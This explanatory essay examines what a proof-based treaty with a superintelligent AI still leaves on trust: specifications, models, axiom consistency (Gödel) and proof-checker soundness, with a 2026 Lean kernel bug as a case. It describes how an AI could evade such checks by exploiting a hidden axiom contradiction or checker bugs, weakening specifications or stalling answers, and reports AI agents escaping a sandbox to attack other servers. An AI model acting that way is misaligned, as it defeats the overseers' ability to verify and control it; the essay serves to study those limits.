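# What a Proof-Based Treaty with a Superintelligent AI Must Still Take on Trust

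## What a proof-based agreement would check

A proof-based agreement is a proposed treaty between humans and an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than they are. The AI would supply mathematical proofs that it keeps the terms, and the humans would check the proofs instead of judging whether the AI is honest. Nobody has concluded such a treaty, but its ingredients exist separately. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to run an untrusted program safely by requiring a proof that it is safe, and AI risk researchers have recently begun designing bargains with AI systems. Cleo Nardo, in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), describes deals in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans compensate it later if they can verify that it complied.

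Verifying compliance is the hard part of an agreement with a superintelligent AI. An AI that is superintelligent, meaning it outdoes the best humans at nearly everything, could presumably also outdo them at writing reassuring reports and behaving well while inspectors watch. Proof is attractive because a valid proof is valid no matter who wrote it or why.

Such a treaty might contain this clause: *the AI shall run no copy of itself on a machine outside the public register.* The register lists the computers on which the AI may run, so people know where to look and what to switch off. The AI is the prover, which must show that it has complied, and the humans and their machines are the verifier.

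### Hard to find, easy to check

It may take someone a few minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they need only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 work, even if the suggestion came from someone they don't trust. Many problems are similarly easier to check than to solve, and mathematical proof is an extreme case.

A formal proof is a derivation so complete that a program, called the checker, can test each step against fixed rules. It starts from axioms, which are statements the parties accept without proof, and every later line must follow from earlier lines by one of the rules. For example, if one rule lets a general statement apply to a named case, the checker accepts "machine 12 has an owner" after the lines "every machine on the register has an owner" and "machine 12 is on the register". The checker only compares strings of symbols, so the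 prover's reasons for choosing a line don't affect the result.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10<sup>2000</sup> strings of length 1,000, and nearly all of them are meaningless, but the time needed to check one string is roughly proportional to its length. The checker can also be simple. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites one of about 300 lines of code for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. It can be that short because Metamath proofs include every step, and each step only applies an axiom or an earlier result. Most other systems let an author leave out steps and write a command that makes the computer find them. The developers of Metamath Zero, a later, similar language, say that checking Metamath's entire main library takes about 1 to 10 seconds. In 2023 Metamath had more than 23,000 proved theorems.

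The verifier can be weaker than the prover in ways other than speed. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, retells a textbook example in which a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two wallets differ in colour. The verifier hides the wallets behind her back, randomly swaps them or leaves them as they were, and asks the prover which is which. A prover who sees no difference guesses right half the time, so he would pass twenty rounds only about once in a million tries. If he does pass, she can be nearly certain of a difference she cannot see. This is an interactive proof, a protocol in which random challenges expose a false claim with high probability, and Carlson wanted humans to question a much stronger AI in this way. He also concedes that the field lacks a precise definition of "safety", which makes a claim of safety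 harder to test than a claim about wallets.

Tests and inspections take less effort than proof, but they can't establish that the register clause holds. A single unregistered copy refutes the clause, but however many machines pass inspection, the next one may hold such a copy. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) illustrates the point with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment for its AI agents. The agents combined weaknesses that no test had covered, escaped through the component that fetched software packages, and attacked the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

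A proof can cover every case without checking them one by one. The usual method, which Kang and Kim set out, uses an invariant. This is a property that holds at the start, that every permitted step preserves, and that rules out a violation while it holds. For the register clause, the invariant might be "every running copy sits on a registered machine". If this is true on the first day and no step the system can take makes it false, then by induction it is true after any number of steps.

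### From safe programs to provable contracts

Necula and Lee (1996) put the asymmetry to practical use in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants it to run a program supplies the program with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof before running the program. They called this package proof-carrying code. A year later, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula stressed that the host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority for this, because it doesn't matter who wrote the program.

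Tegmark and Omohundro, a physicist and an AI researcher, want to extend the method from small programs to all advanced AI. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as proof-carrying code. That code runs on provably compliant hardware, meaning chips and devices that cannot run anything else. Provable contracts govern physical actions by having secure hardware check that an action meets a formal specification before it happens. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not start without a proof of safety. Humans control the specification, with AI help. The AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, however long or complex the proof is.

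Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim is that intelligence gives no advantage against proof, because even the most powerful AI cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. This is right, but only in the narrow sense that nobody can derive a false statement from true axioms by valid rules. The verifier has only a machine's report that a program accepted a file, and a superintelligence trying to cheat has no reason to attempt an impossible proof when it could attack the program, the machine or the wording of the statement being proved. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize part of this problem. They write that the security of their system rests on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they mention a known attack in which a rare instruction slowly charges a hidden capacitor in a chip until it opens a back door.

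They also argue that proof is the only path to a controllable AI. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find that way. The inference holds for a finite machine, but the proof may be no better than a list of every state the machine can be in. Kang and Kim note that a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. At 300 bits, less than a line of text, that already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof can exist in principle and still be too long for even a superintelligence to write down.

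In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet find the kind of proofs their plan needed. Later progress has supported that part of the plan. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checkable proofs. It is less settled what the verifier must believe to rely on such a proof.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a worked-out provable contract, though on a small, domestic scale. A family's software agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The agency's agent works inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and must attach a proof to every action. When it tries to book a partner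 hotel that pays the agency commission, the booking does not run because the agent has no proof that the hotel qualifies. When it tries to send the passport elsewhere, following instructions in a malicious email, that fails too. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect greed or trickery, which it has no means of doing.

The design works because the Airlock is the agent's only channel to the world. A superintelligence that is spread across registered machines and deals with people and companies is not confined to a single channel.

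### One clause, from treaty text to action

Suppose the treaty releases the AI's computing budget one quarter at a time, and each release depends on a check of the register clause.

The clause is written in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot process. People therefore write a specification, a formal statement of what the AI must prove, and in it they decide what counts as a copy and what counts as running one. Every later step concerns the specification rather than the treaty. People have to assume that the two mean the same thing, because the treaty is not mathematics and so no proof can establish the match. Writing the specification is riskier when AI helps. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and all the proofs, and its designers assume that any agent may weaken a specification until it is trivial. They therefore require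 human review before a specification enters the trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean.

A specification is about symbols, so somebody must also supply a model, which lays down which symbols stand for which computers, cables and programs. The register clause makes the model unusually demanding, because the clause is about machines *outside* the register, which the verifier does not control. A proof about the registered machines could show that none of them ever sends the AI's code out. To conclude that the clause holds, the humans must also assume that no copy had left before the treaty began and that the model omits no way out. In Kang and Kim's example, the second assumption fails. In the model behind the July tests, the package component only fetched packages, but the real one could also be made to send requests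 of its own. A proof of safety for that model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Tegmark and Omohundro would close the gap by having all powerful hardware everywhere refuse code without a proof. The humans would then have to make an assumption about every chip factory in the world, rather than about the whereabouts of one AI.

Next the AI searches for a proof. The humans don't need to trust its motives, methods or effort, but they do have to trust that the axioms are consistent, which means that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. If the axioms were inconsistent, any statement could be proved from them, including the statement that the AI behaves well.

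The AI hands over a file, and the checker accepts or rejects it. The humans assume the checker is sound, meaning it accepts no false claim. Widely used checkers have had bugs that made this assumption false, including some in 2026.

Anyone with some training can read the checker's 300 lines of Python, but those lines run on an interpreter, an operating system and a processor that are far larger. The verifier assumes that all of these run the checker correctly, and that the program on the disk today is the one the experts examined last month.

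Then a person reads the verdict. "Accepted" is informative only if the machine checked this quarter's proof against the agreed specification, and the rest of the world learns the verdict only if that person reports it truthfully. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Before anyone acts on an AI's output, the responsible party enters a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that permits additions but no deletions. The entry ties together the output, the proof, the version of the checker and the time, so nobody can later swap one of them or deny the decision. The paper explicitly leaves out of scope free-form prose outputs, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification.

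In the last step, the humans release the budget if the proof passes. If no proof arrives, they can't tell whether the AI broke the clause or kept it and failed to find a proof. The treaty needs a rule for that case, and the cautious rule is to withhold the budget. But withholding it only hurts an AI that has no other source of computing power. An AI with copies running outside the register has another source, so the penalty for breaking the clause works only if the AI has largely kept it.

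### Mechanism, context and what proof cannot replace

These assumptions call for two kinds of trust. Trust in the mechanism covers the axioms, the checker and the machine that runs it. Trust in the context covers everything else people must know before they can draw conclusions about the agreement from the mechanism's result: that the specification captures the treaty, that the model omits no escape route, and that the operator is honest. Either can fail while the other holds. A sound checker may accept a valid proof while a copy of the AI starts up in a rented data centre that the model leaves out. Or the humans may get the wording and the model right but use a checker that a specially crafted file can fool.

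The mechanism is easier to work on than the context. Engineers can take it apart, test it, and build a second one to compare the answers. Context can't be inspected part by part, and confidence in it comes from institutions, track records and common sense, all of which a superintelligence could try to influence.

Kang and Kim make a similar division. They argue that an accepted proof makes a real system safe only if the checker is sound, the axioms are consistent, the definitions are adequate and the model fits the system, and that the proof establishes none of these four conditions. Soundness and consistency are mathematical statements, so a further proof can address them. Mathematicians can prove a checker correct within another theory, or prove a set of axioms consistent from stronger axioms, but then the other theory and the stronger axioms need the same treatment. This is still useful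 because it replaces a new, untested claim about each new system with one shared claim about the axioms, which people have studied for a century. Definitions and models don't allow this, since only a comparison with the world, or with what people meant, can show them to be wrong.

An assumption is irreducible if people can make it smaller or move it somewhere else but cannot replace it with another proof. Many assumptions are reducible. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a payment routine that must register each instruction before submitting it. A client could take that on trust, but a programmer can prove it from the code, given working storage and faithful execution. The assumption that the payment company guards its credentials, however, is irreducible. For such assumptions, they propose that the parties name who answers for each one, reduce the risk by testing and monitoring,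 or write down that they accept it. A treaty with a superintelligence would need a similar record of what it leaves unproved, but accountability would be harder to establish. A travel agency that breaks its word can pay compensation, but it is not obvious who could make a superintelligence do so.

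## The axioms: what Gödel's theorem leaves unproved

The whole agreement depends on the axioms being consistent, so the humans would like the AI to prove that too. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules of inference, generally cannot prove its own consistency.

### Gödel's second theorem

Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so logicians can give each one a code number, and checking a proof becomes a calculation on numbers. For a theory T, "No number is the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1" is then a statement about whole numbers. Logicians write it as Con(T) and use it to express that T is consistent.

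Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that T does not prove Con(T) if four conditions hold:

- T is consistent.
- A program can tell which statements are axioms of T.
- T contains enough arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* puts the minimum for the standard proofs at about the level of primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory described below.
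- Con(T) uses the ordinary definition of a proof.

The last condition excludes a trick that uses J. Barkley Rosser's definition of proof, under which a proof counts only if no proof of the opposite statement has a smaller code. There is a very short proof that 0 ≠ 1, so proofs of 0 = 1 with larger codes don't count, and a theory can easily "prove itself consistent". Some inconsistent theories also count as consistent under this definition.

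To prove the theorem, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "no number is the code of a proof of G". If T proved G, such a code would exist, and T could verify it by calculation and would therefore also prove the negation of G. So a consistent T does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

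Some theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. A program can decide every statement in this arithmetic. But a treaty about computers must describe how programs run, which this arithmetic can't express.

A stronger theory can prove T consistent. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. But anyone who relies on that proof has to assume that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove either. A recent case is New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937 and whose consistency was an open question for decades. The project *New Foundations is consistent* built a model of a related theory in Lean, a language and checker for formal proofs, and a theorem on paper connects the two theories. Someone who trusts Lean's logic no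 longer has to assume separately that New Foundations is consistent, but their trust in Lean's logic is still an assumption.

Even a theory that did prove its own consistency would offer no reassurance, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one.

### A contradiction only the prover knows

Suppose the AI discovers a proof of 0 = 1 from the agreed axioms and tells nobody. It can then prove the register clause in two more steps. From "0 = 1" it infers "0 = 1 or the register clause holds", because an "or" statement follows from either half. The axioms also give 0 ≠ 1, which rules out the first half and leaves the clause. Every line follows the rules, so even a bug-free checker accepts the file. The AI can prove every other clause the same way, and can reuse the contradiction next quarter.

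A human reader might not notice that a proof relied on inconsistent axioms. A line reading "0 = 1" would be suspicious, but the AI could write an ordinary-looking proof by contradiction that assumes an unregistered copy exists and reaches an absurdity after a million lines. The reader would have to see that the absurdity followed from the axioms alone, without the assumption about the copy.

An audit of the axioms wouldn't expose a hidden contradiction either. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual describes a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, directly or through other proofs. This catches a prover who adds a new axiom, such as Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs, which can be used to prove anything. But the manual warns that Lean cannot check whether axioms are consistent, and a proof that exploited such a contradiction would depend only on axioms everyone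 had approved.

Experts have approved inconsistent axioms before. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his logical system for arithmetic in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that one of its axioms led to a contradiction. Mathematicians have used Peano arithmetic and ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction in either, though finding one would have made them famous. That makes a contradiction in Peano arithmetic very unlikely. But most of the searching was done by humans, so it is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could find, particularly in the strongest theories, which assume more and so could more easily be inconsistent.

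### How little a "for every *n*" clause needs

The humans don't have to believe that the axioms are true. For many clauses it is enough that they are consistent.

Suppose T contains basic arithmetic and proves a false claim of the form "for every *n*, P(*n*)", where P is decidable, meaning that a calculation always settles whether a given number has the property.

1. Since the claim is false, there is a particular number *k* without the property P.
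2. P is decidable, so a finite calculation shows that *k* lacks it.
3. T can reproduce the calculation line by line, so T proves "not P(*k*)".
4. T also proves "P(*k*)", as a case of "for every *n*, P(*n*)".

T is therefore inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the claim is true. Even Robinson arithmetic, a theory with seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, is strong enough for the third step.

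The register clause can take this form. Let P(*n*) be "after *n* steps of the model, every running copy is on a registered machine". A computer can test P(*n*) by running the model for *n* steps and checking where the copies are. If the outside world can send inputs to the system, *n* can encode a list of inputs and the number of steps. When the clause has this form, a verifier who doubts that infinite sets exist can still accept a proof that uses them, provided that the theory of infinite sets is consistent.

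The argument also limits the length of a dangerous contradiction to roughly that of the AI's proof plus the calculation that exposes the violation. The humans therefore need only assume that there is no contradiction up to that length. Gödel's theorem does not forbid a theory to prove this about itself. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, recalls work by Pavel Pudlák from 1986, which implies that Peano arithmetic can prove it has no contradiction of length up to *m*, and that the proof grows only polynomially with *m*. This doesn't help someone who doubts Peano arithmetic, because the proof is itself in Peano arithmetic and can't be trusted if that theory is inconsistent. The length may also be enormous, since the calculation might need to simulate months of the AI's activity.

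### Promises without a deadline

Suppose another clause requires that every inspection request is eventually answered, which has the form "for every request there is a time at which the answer comes". Consistent axioms could prove this clause even if it were false, as a slightly artificial example shows.

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent produces a theory that is also consistent, even though the added axiom is false. If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

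An AI could handle each request by checking the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and only then answering. The enlarged theory proves that such a number exists, so it also proves that the AI eventually answers every request. In fact the AI never answers any, so it breaks the clause even though the axioms are consistent and a checker would accept the proof.

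A consistent theory can contain such a falsehood because the axioms of arithmetic hold both for the ordinary whole numbers and in non-standard models, which contain those numbers followed by extra elements larger than all of them. In a model of the enlarged theory, the "code" of the contradiction is one of these extra elements. The answer comes only after a non-standard number of steps, so an inspector would never receive it.

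To rely on a proof that something "eventually" happens, the humans need the theory to be 1-consistent, which means roughly that it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with property P", for decidable P. If a 1-consistent theory proves that every request is eventually answered, then for each particular request it proves that an answer time exists, and that statement is true. Nobody would choose PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent for a treaty, but an AI might propose a less obviously bad axiom that makes its proofs shorter. Evidence that the new axiom is consistent with the old ones would justify accepting it for the register clause but not for the inspection clause.

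A deadline avoids the problem. If the clause says "every request is answered within a million steps", a computer can check any given request by running the model for a million steps after the request arrives. The clause is then a "for every *n*" claim about a decidable property, so consistency is again enough. The perverse AI can't pass, because the enlarged theory can reproduce the million-step calculation showing that it gave no answer. The deadline may vary with the request, giving bigger questions more time, as long as the treaty includes a formula for calculating it.

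With a deadline, someone has to choose the number of steps, and an honest system that answers one step late is in breach. But a clause that only requires an answer "eventually" would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can never catch a violation, however long they wait.

### A scale of strength

It matters which theory the humans have to assume consistent. The theories below are listed from weak to strong, and each proves everything about whole numbers that the ones above it prove.

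| Theory | What it assumes | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson arithmetic | Seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication | Reproducing any finite calculation |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) | Rules for functions computable with loops whose length is fixed in advance, and induction for statements without "for all" or "there is" | Reasoning about formulas and proofs |
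| Peano arithmetic (PA) | Induction for every statement about whole numbers | Most theorems about whole numbers |
| ZFC | Infinite sets, sets of all subsets, and the axiom of choice | All ordinary mathematics, and the consistency of PA |
| Lean's logic | An endless ladder of universes, each a collection of types | The consistency of ZFC, and more |

Lean's place at the bottom of the table may be surprising, since programmers use it to verify ordinary software. Logicians measure its strength with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by taking all subsets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC is then consistent, so, as *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains, ZFC cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, and anyone who wants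 one has to add its existence as an axiom.

The logician Mario Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC stays consistent after adding, for each whole number *n*, the assumption that *n* inaccessible cardinals exist. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so some *n* is enough for it. Carneiro's proof was about Lean 3, however, and in *Lean4Lean* he writes that two features of Lean 4 affect the theory enough that the proof no longer applies directly, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

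The two systems also match in the opposite direction, because Lean can build models of ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals. But two theories can be consistent under the same conditions and still prove different things. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC and ZFC plus the statement that ZFC is inconsistent, and remark that a proof in the second would hardly persuade anyone. They therefore prove the stronger result that Lean and ZFC with these cardinals prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Rute and Olšák (2025), in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, had sketched the main idea for whole numbers on a Lean forum, which is that each system contains a model of the other, and the whole numbers inside the model correspond to the ones outside it.

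A Lean proof of the register clause is therefore as good as a proof in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, but it needs the same assumption, which is a strong one for a statement about where some programs run.

### Proving a clause in the weakest theory that suffices

A contradiction in PRA would also be a contradiction in PA, ZFC and Lean, but not the other way round. If the treaty accepts only proofs in PRA, the humans need to assume only that PRA is consistent, and many logicians treat PRA as unproblematic. The AI could not then exploit a contradiction in the theory of inaccessible cardinals.

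PRA may well be enough for the register clause. Checking the clause's invariant, that every running copy sits on a registered machine, only requires comparing two finite lists. A program can do that, so PRA allows induction on it. The proof must also show that each step preserves the invariant, which should be elementary too if it only requires going through the program's cases. Invariants that involve cleverer mathematics could need stronger axioms.

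Some true statements about whole numbers do need stronger axioms than PA. A well-known example is Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers grow enormously at first but always come down to zero. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) lists it among the statements that PA can prove for each separate case but not for all cases at once. The theorem says only that each sequence eventually reaches zero, which can take far longer than any inspector could wait. A clause with a practical deadline is less likely to need such strong axioms.

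It is hard to reduce the axioms a proof relies on once it has been written. In a forum exchange about Fermat's Last Theorem (Buzzard and Rute, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tells the logician Jason Rute that Carneiro had thought about processing Lean proofs to show they don't need inaccessible cardinals. This is apparently difficult because universes appear everywhere in Lean's theory. In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, Carneiro discussed a tool for checking whether Lean proofs can be replayed in ZFC. Even with such a tool, the humans would still have to assume ZFC.

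It is simpler for a treaty to require a proof in a weak theory from the start. The AI can still use any mathematics to search for the proof, because the humans check only the final file. Proofs in a weak theory can be much longer, and some clauses may have no proof in it, but finding and writing the proof is the AI's job. The humans only have to accept a longer check and the risk that an honest AI fails to find a proof.

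If a clause does need PA, there is further evidence that PA is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency using an assumption of a different kind from PA's own axioms, that every descent through a certain ordering ends. A simpler ordering of this kind uses pairs of whole numbers. Each step down either lowers the second number, or lowers the first and resets the second to anything, so (3, 5) could be followed by (2, 1,000,000). Every such descent ends, because the first number can drop only finitely many times and the second can only fall between those drops. Gentzen's ordering is much longer, and mathematicians measure it by the infinite ordinal number ε<sub>0</sub>. He assigned each proof in PA a place in the ordering and gave a procedure that would turn any proof of 0 = 1 into another with a lower place. A contradiction in PA would therefore start a descent that never ends,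 contrary to his assumption. Apart from that assumption, the argument needs only PRA.

Gentzen did not escape Gödel's theorem, since PA cannot prove induction up to ε<sub>0</sub>, which his proof assumes. PA comes close, though, because Gentzen also showed, as Gadsby notes, that it proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε<sub>0</sub>. *Formalism 25* (2025) reports the objection that such reasoning is not strictly finitistic, meaning it goes beyond concrete operations on finite objects. That is a fair objection to Gentzen's proof as a final foundation, but the proof is still valuable to a verifier. Someone unsure about induction for arbitrarily complicated statements can think about descending sequences instead, and the two kinds of evidence support each other. The usual consistency proofs for ZFC assume even larger infinities, which are harder to believe in than ZFC itself.

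### Artemov's claim that arithmetic proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts the mathematics of Gödel's theorem but disputes its usual reading, because he denies that Con(PA) expresses what people mean by consistency. For David Hilbert, who wanted to secure mathematics with consistency proofs, consistency was in effect an endless series of statements, "derivation D does not end in a contradiction", one for each D. Con(PA) combines the series into one sentence about every number. In non-standard models that sentence also covers the extra elements, which code no actual derivation, so Artemov regards it as too strong.

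Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, proposes that a proof of such a series should have two parts. A selector is a procedure that produces a proof of each statement in the series, and a verifier is a single proof that the procedure always works. He gives both for the consistency of PA. Given a derivation D, the selector finds how complicated its formulas are. PA can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all its statements at once. Using the definition for the right level, the selector shows line by line that everything in D is true, so 0 = 1, which is false, does not occur in D. The verifier is a proof in PA that this procedure always produces a correct PA proof.

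Critics objected early on that this makes proof too easy. Chow (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, gave the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If anyone proves it by any method, a calculation confirms each case, so the whole series of cases would seem to count as provable by elementary means. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, denied that his view implies this, and his later definition requires a proof within the theory that the selector works for every case.

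The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck then examined a weaker condition, that the theory provably proves, for each number, that it is not the code of a contradiction. Even PA plus the axiom 0 = 1 meets this condition, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that he had discussed this condition only to reject it.

Adding an explicit selector does not alone remove the difficulty. Grobner describes a selector that satisfies the formal definition but, when given a real contradiction, uses it to "prove" that it isn't a contradiction. Grobner therefore also asks for a check of the axioms used in each derivation, and shows that Artemov's method then extends to ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) excludes the bad selector by requiring a meaningful informal proof alongside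 the formal one. He points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem requires a similar judgement to exclude Rosser's trick.

Gadsby shows that a theory T can prove by a selector that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, T only has to prove the empty statement that if T is consistent, then T is consistent.

Artemov also claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. He may be right that Gödel's theorem does not stop a system from certifying its derivations one at a time. But if the AI found a real contradiction D in PA, Artemov's selector, applied to D, would still produce a proof in PA that D is not a contradiction. Artemov correctly answers that the informal proof would fail if PA were inconsistent. But that proof relies on the same principles of induction as PA, so a verifier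 who doubts those principles cannot independently tell that it hasn't failed. However the dispute over the meaning of consistency is settled, the humans in a treaty must still assume that PA has no contradiction.

### Why the axioms are not the whole assumption

A treaty could list its axioms and still leave out most of its assumptions. For example, *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in Lean that if every statement is either true or false, then ZF is consistent. ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof must rely on very strong assumptions. Yet Lean's list of the axioms the theorem depends on is empty.

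The strength comes from Lean's built-in rules. Under ZF's axiom of replacement, if a condition picks out exactly one object for each member of a set, those objects also form a set. In Lean, a proof that exactly one object exists does not normally provide the object. Carneiro found that a rule for defining functions by recursion can make up for this well enough, without the axiom of choice that one would naturally expect to need. A treaty that measured risk by counting axioms would therefore assign this proof no risk, even though it relies on the strength of the built-in rules.

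The parties cannot make the list of rules complete by writing them all down as axioms. Lewis Carroll explained why in a short 1895 dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. He refuses to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still refuses Z, and asks for a premise (D), that if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true, and so on without end.

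Adding premises can't help the Tortoise, because he won't draw the conclusion. Logicians can turn many rules into axioms, and some systems keep only one or two rules, but nothing follows from the axioms in a system with no rules. Someone or something eventually has to apply a rule instead of adding another statement about it. In a proof-based agreement the checker does this, so the rules the humans actually accept are the ones in its code.

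## The proof checker: a false disproof accepted in 2026

On July 25, 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. Lothar Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof had no gaps, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that does the final check of every proof, and nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. They accepted it even though it was invalid because it exploited a bug in each program.

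The fault was in the kernel's code, not the axioms. The code allowed the crucial step, which Lean's logic forbids. For a verifier this is as bad as inconsistent axioms, since anyone who knew how to exploit the bug could have made the kernel accept any statement, including the register clause.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives the dates in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in nanoda, Bailey's checker, about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Nanoda was fixed straight away, so only a week-old version accepted Kumar's file. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of False, a statement from which everything follows, and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and issued a new release the same day.

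Kumar did not mean to deceive anyone for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, he used the bug as a cheeky way to launch his company, which uses Candle, a checker he co-wrote that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Everyone who reviewed the disproof, including the AI model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. But they had reason to review it, because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be a sensation. Everyone would expect a proof that the AI has kept the register clause for another quarter, so few people would open the file.

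### Two bugs, one file

Lean sorts expressions into types, such as whole numbers, lists of whole numbers, and proofs of a particular statement. To verify a proof, the kernel checks that the expression given as the proof belongs to the type of proofs of the theorem. It must therefore reject every ill-typed expression, such as the square root of a list.

Users can define new types by saying how to build their members. For example, a tree might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested, because the new type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type that spells out the list for this particular case. Some types also have a phantom parameter, which appears in the type's name but in none of its contents. Phantom parameters dropped out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expressions supplied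 for them. An ill-typed expression there was enough to derive False.

Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, does check that place, so anyone who typed such a definition into an ordinary Lean file would have got an error. The attack bypassed the front end with a small program that passes the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested banning such programs, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to catch bad definitions without help from the front end.

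nanoda did inspect the place that the kernel skipped. Its bug concerned projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a structured value, such as the first coordinate of a pair. A projection names the type of the value it works on, and the old nanoda didn't check the name. Kumar's file put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where Lean's kernel never looked.

Kumar believes the timing was chance, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If the model had read the report, attackers can learn from a published repair how to fool everyone who hasn't installed it, so the humans in a treaty need to update quickly. If models can find such bugs unaided, quick updates help less,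 because the prover may know of bugs that nobody has reported.

### Do separate checkers fail separately?

In March 2026 de Moura had argued that running several checkers protects against such attacks, since an attacker would need the same bug in every one. Kumar's file shows that an attacker needs only one file that every checker accepts, even if each accepts it for a different reason.

De Moura later defended the second checker more modestly, saying that the attack needed two distinct bugs and that an up-to-date version of nanoda would have stopped it. That is true, and two bugs can't always be combined, because one checker may reject the step that exploits the other's bug. The value of a second checker therefore depends on how often both wrongly accept the same file.

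The classic evidence is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. Each version was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight versions failed. The programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

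An adversary makes this worse. If two programs fail on the same one file in a million, random use will rarely hit it, but a prover that chooses its own file needs to find only that one.

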